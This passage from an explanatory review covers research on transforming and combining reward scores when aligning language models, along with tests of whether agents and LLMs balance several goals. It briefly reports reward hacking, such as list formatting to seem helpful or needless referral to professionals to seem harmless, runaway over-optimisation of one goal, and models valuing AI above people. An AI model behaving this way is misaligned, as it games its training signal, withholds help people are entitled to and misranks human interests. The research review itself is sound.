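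Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the settings and may not carry over to much larger models. They also define a version that transforms both scores, but report results only for transforming one at a time.

### A curve based on probability

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had earlier derived a similar curve from probabilities. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. If the reward model is right, a response with score r is good with probability

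p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of the reference. They replace the score with ln p, which is nearly a straight line for poor responses and levels off at zero for very good ones. The slope of this curve is 1 − p, the probability that the response is not yet good.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their untransformed scores have the same sum, so training would not favour either. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other. With a penalty weight of 1, training would favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

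The curve also weakens the incentive to raise scores that are already very high. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on the untransformed score favours the second by a factor of 10, compared with only 1.01 for the transformed score. Reward models are probably not accurate enough to tell such responses apart reliably, so the larger factor would mostly amplify their errors.

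The sum of the transformed scores represents the chance that a response is good in every respect only if the judgements are independent for a given response. Wang and colleagues assume this because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgements interact. The assumption resembles the one behind additive functions and could fail in a similar way. For example, if judges who find a medical answer helpful also tend to find it harmless, multiplying the two probabilities underestimates the chance that it is good in both respects.

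### Where the curve should bend

A reward model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same question, so its scores have no fixed zero. It could score every response to one question between 4 and 6 and every response to another between −6 and −4, and swapping the two ranges would not change its predictions. With the settings that Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose, improving a response from 4 to 6 adds 0.34 to the transformed score, while improving one from −6 to −4 adds 4, about twelve times as much. This difference may come only from the arbitrary position of zero.

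Wang and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate reference score for each question. For harmlessness, they use the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimate a score that would beat 85% of the starting model's responses to the same question. When they used a reference of zero for every question instead, applying the curve did worse than using the untransformed score. Subtracting the references without applying the curve made no difference, as theory predicts.

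Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe their fixed threshold as more principled and scalable than one that depends on context. It is simpler, but Wang and colleagues have the better argument about scores learned from comparisons. Diminishing returns can do harm if they begin before a response is good enough.

The references also act as weights. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes returns on helpfulness diminish sooner, which shifts training towards harmlessness. Developers can look at a reference response and decide whether it is good enough, which is a more concrete question than how much helpfulness matters.

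Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with several penalty weights and used two other models as judges. In tests on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, training on the transformed score gave better results than training on the original score at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced shortcuts, such as writing answers as lists to seem helpful or telling people to consult a professional to seem harmless.

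Wang and colleagues also tested both goals together without further training the language model. They drew up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Responses chosen by the transformed sum succeeded more often than those chosen by the weighted sum, even though they tried nine weights for the weighted sum and reported the best. This difference can't be explained by luck in training the language model, so it is stronger evidence for diminishing returns than the Gemma result. But both experiments used small models and only two goals.

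### Curves in simulated worlds

Smith and colleagues had already tested concave curves on agents that learn by trial and error in simple grid worlds. Each agent received one reward for its task and another for avoiding harm. In one world, it had to carry bottles to a destination, but it might drop and break one whenever it carried two at once. In another, it had to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where the box would be stuck forever.

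They compared several curves with the method that brings safety up to a threshold before pursuing the task. One was the split curve, which is logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses. Another used the exponential, 1 − e^(−x), for both, so gains could never be worth more than 1. They also multiplied one reward by factors from 0.01 to 100 to see whether each method's results depended on the units. The table shows average scores (higher is better) during learning in the world with breakable bottles.

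| Rewards | Split curve | Same exponential for gains and losses | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.57 | 4.61 | 2.55 |
| Task reward × 100 | 5.38 | −16.27 | 2.04 |
| Safety reward × 100 | −4.33 | 4.00 | −0.21 |

The split curve still performed well when the task reward grew, but not when the safety reward did. The other exponential curve had the opposite weakness. Across all four worlds and nine scalings, the split curve beat the threshold method in 23 of 36 cases, often by very little. The two methods performed almost equally well after learning finished, so the split curve's main advantage was fewer mistakes during learning.

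Rescaling a reward could also make every method fail. When Smith and colleagues divided the safety reward by 100 in the world with the box, all five methods scored about −15, compared with about 11 for the best methods on the original rewards. The rewards still needed sensible units, even with the curves. Smith and colleagues did not compare the curves with simply adding the rewards, so the experiments do not show that the curves are better.

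### Whether agents learn to balance their goals

A reward function with the right shape makes balanced behaviour the best option, but an agent may still fail to learn it. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested this in small grid worlds where both too little and too much food or drink lower the score. He trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps each, in several configurations. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, which was shown its rewards during a practice episode but not during the test. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules.

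| Task | Random moves | Best learning algorithm | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as much food as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food near a target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink near targets | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, and collect gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The best learning algorithm and GPT-4o-mini both collected food almost perfectly when more was always better. When they had to stop at a target, they did about as badly as an agent moving at random. The tasks were possible, since handwritten rules succeeded at them. The best learning algorithm still scored about −73 on the single-target task when it was trained and tested on the same map, so familiarity with the map helped only a little.

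This suggests that a concave reward does not automatically produce balance, but the evidence from language models is weak. Pihlakas ran GPT-4o-mini, which was small for its time and is now old, only once on each task. The tasks also required the model to navigate a map described in text, so some of its failures may have had little to do with balancing goals.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose later removed the map. In *BioBlue* (2025), language models choose how much to consume at each step and receive their current levels and rewards as text. One test closely resembles the problem of the woman and her hours. The model divides a capped amount of consumption between two goals, each with diminishing returns, so it does best by pursuing both.

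*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes results for two language models. Both usually kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent targets, they often began well and then drove one quantity far beyond its target, although this lowered their reward. One model increased its consumption at every step. In the test with diminishing returns, both models frequently maximised one goal and ignored the other, a corner solution that the reward function did not favour.

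The models failed well before the conversation became too long for them to process, and they rarely recovered. Telling them explicitly to balance the goals helped considerably but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused this by adding rewards linearly during training. They also suggest that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions, so a few large purchases in a row lead to more. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because the models also fell into pointless repeating patterns, and linear rewards would not explain why they balanced their goals successfully at first. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their developers applied diminishing returns to each reward before adding them together.

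### Measuring a model's exchange rates

Developers need a way to find out what trade-offs a finished model makes, whatever curve they used in training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated the utility functions of 23 language models from the models' choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed each model many pairs of these descriptions and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B".

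Because answers can depend on the wording or the order of the options, they asked repeatedly and swapped the order. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen so that the predicted chance of preferring x to y,

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

matched the answers as closely as possible. Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to the given point. If two outcomes have equal average utilities, the model is predicted to choose each half the time. Such matches give the model's exchange rates, for instance three libraries for one forest.

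Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle, like the preferences among the three flats. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow. They also report cases in which the models' choices placed a higher value on AI systems than on people, despite training meant to prevent such choices.

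The method forces a choice, so it has trouble distinguishing equality from incomparability. If a model's choices between law and music follow the small-improvement pattern, the formula can fit them by giving music a very large spread. For example, suppose a pay rise adds 1 to the average utility of either job, and the spread is 0.3 for law and 10 for music, with or without the rise. The formula then predicts that the model will choose better-paid law over ordinary law 99% of the time, but over ordinary music only 54% of the time. It also predicts that the model will choose better-paid music over ordinary music only 53% of the time. If the model almost always chose the better-paid music job, its preferences would probably have a gap.

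Consistent answers to separate questions also don't guarantee balanced behaviour over time. The models in the consumption tests seemed to understand their goals and often balanced them for many steps before neglecting one. A developer who wants to know a model's exchange rates therefore has to ask which of two outcomes it prefers and also watch how it spends a budget over a long task.
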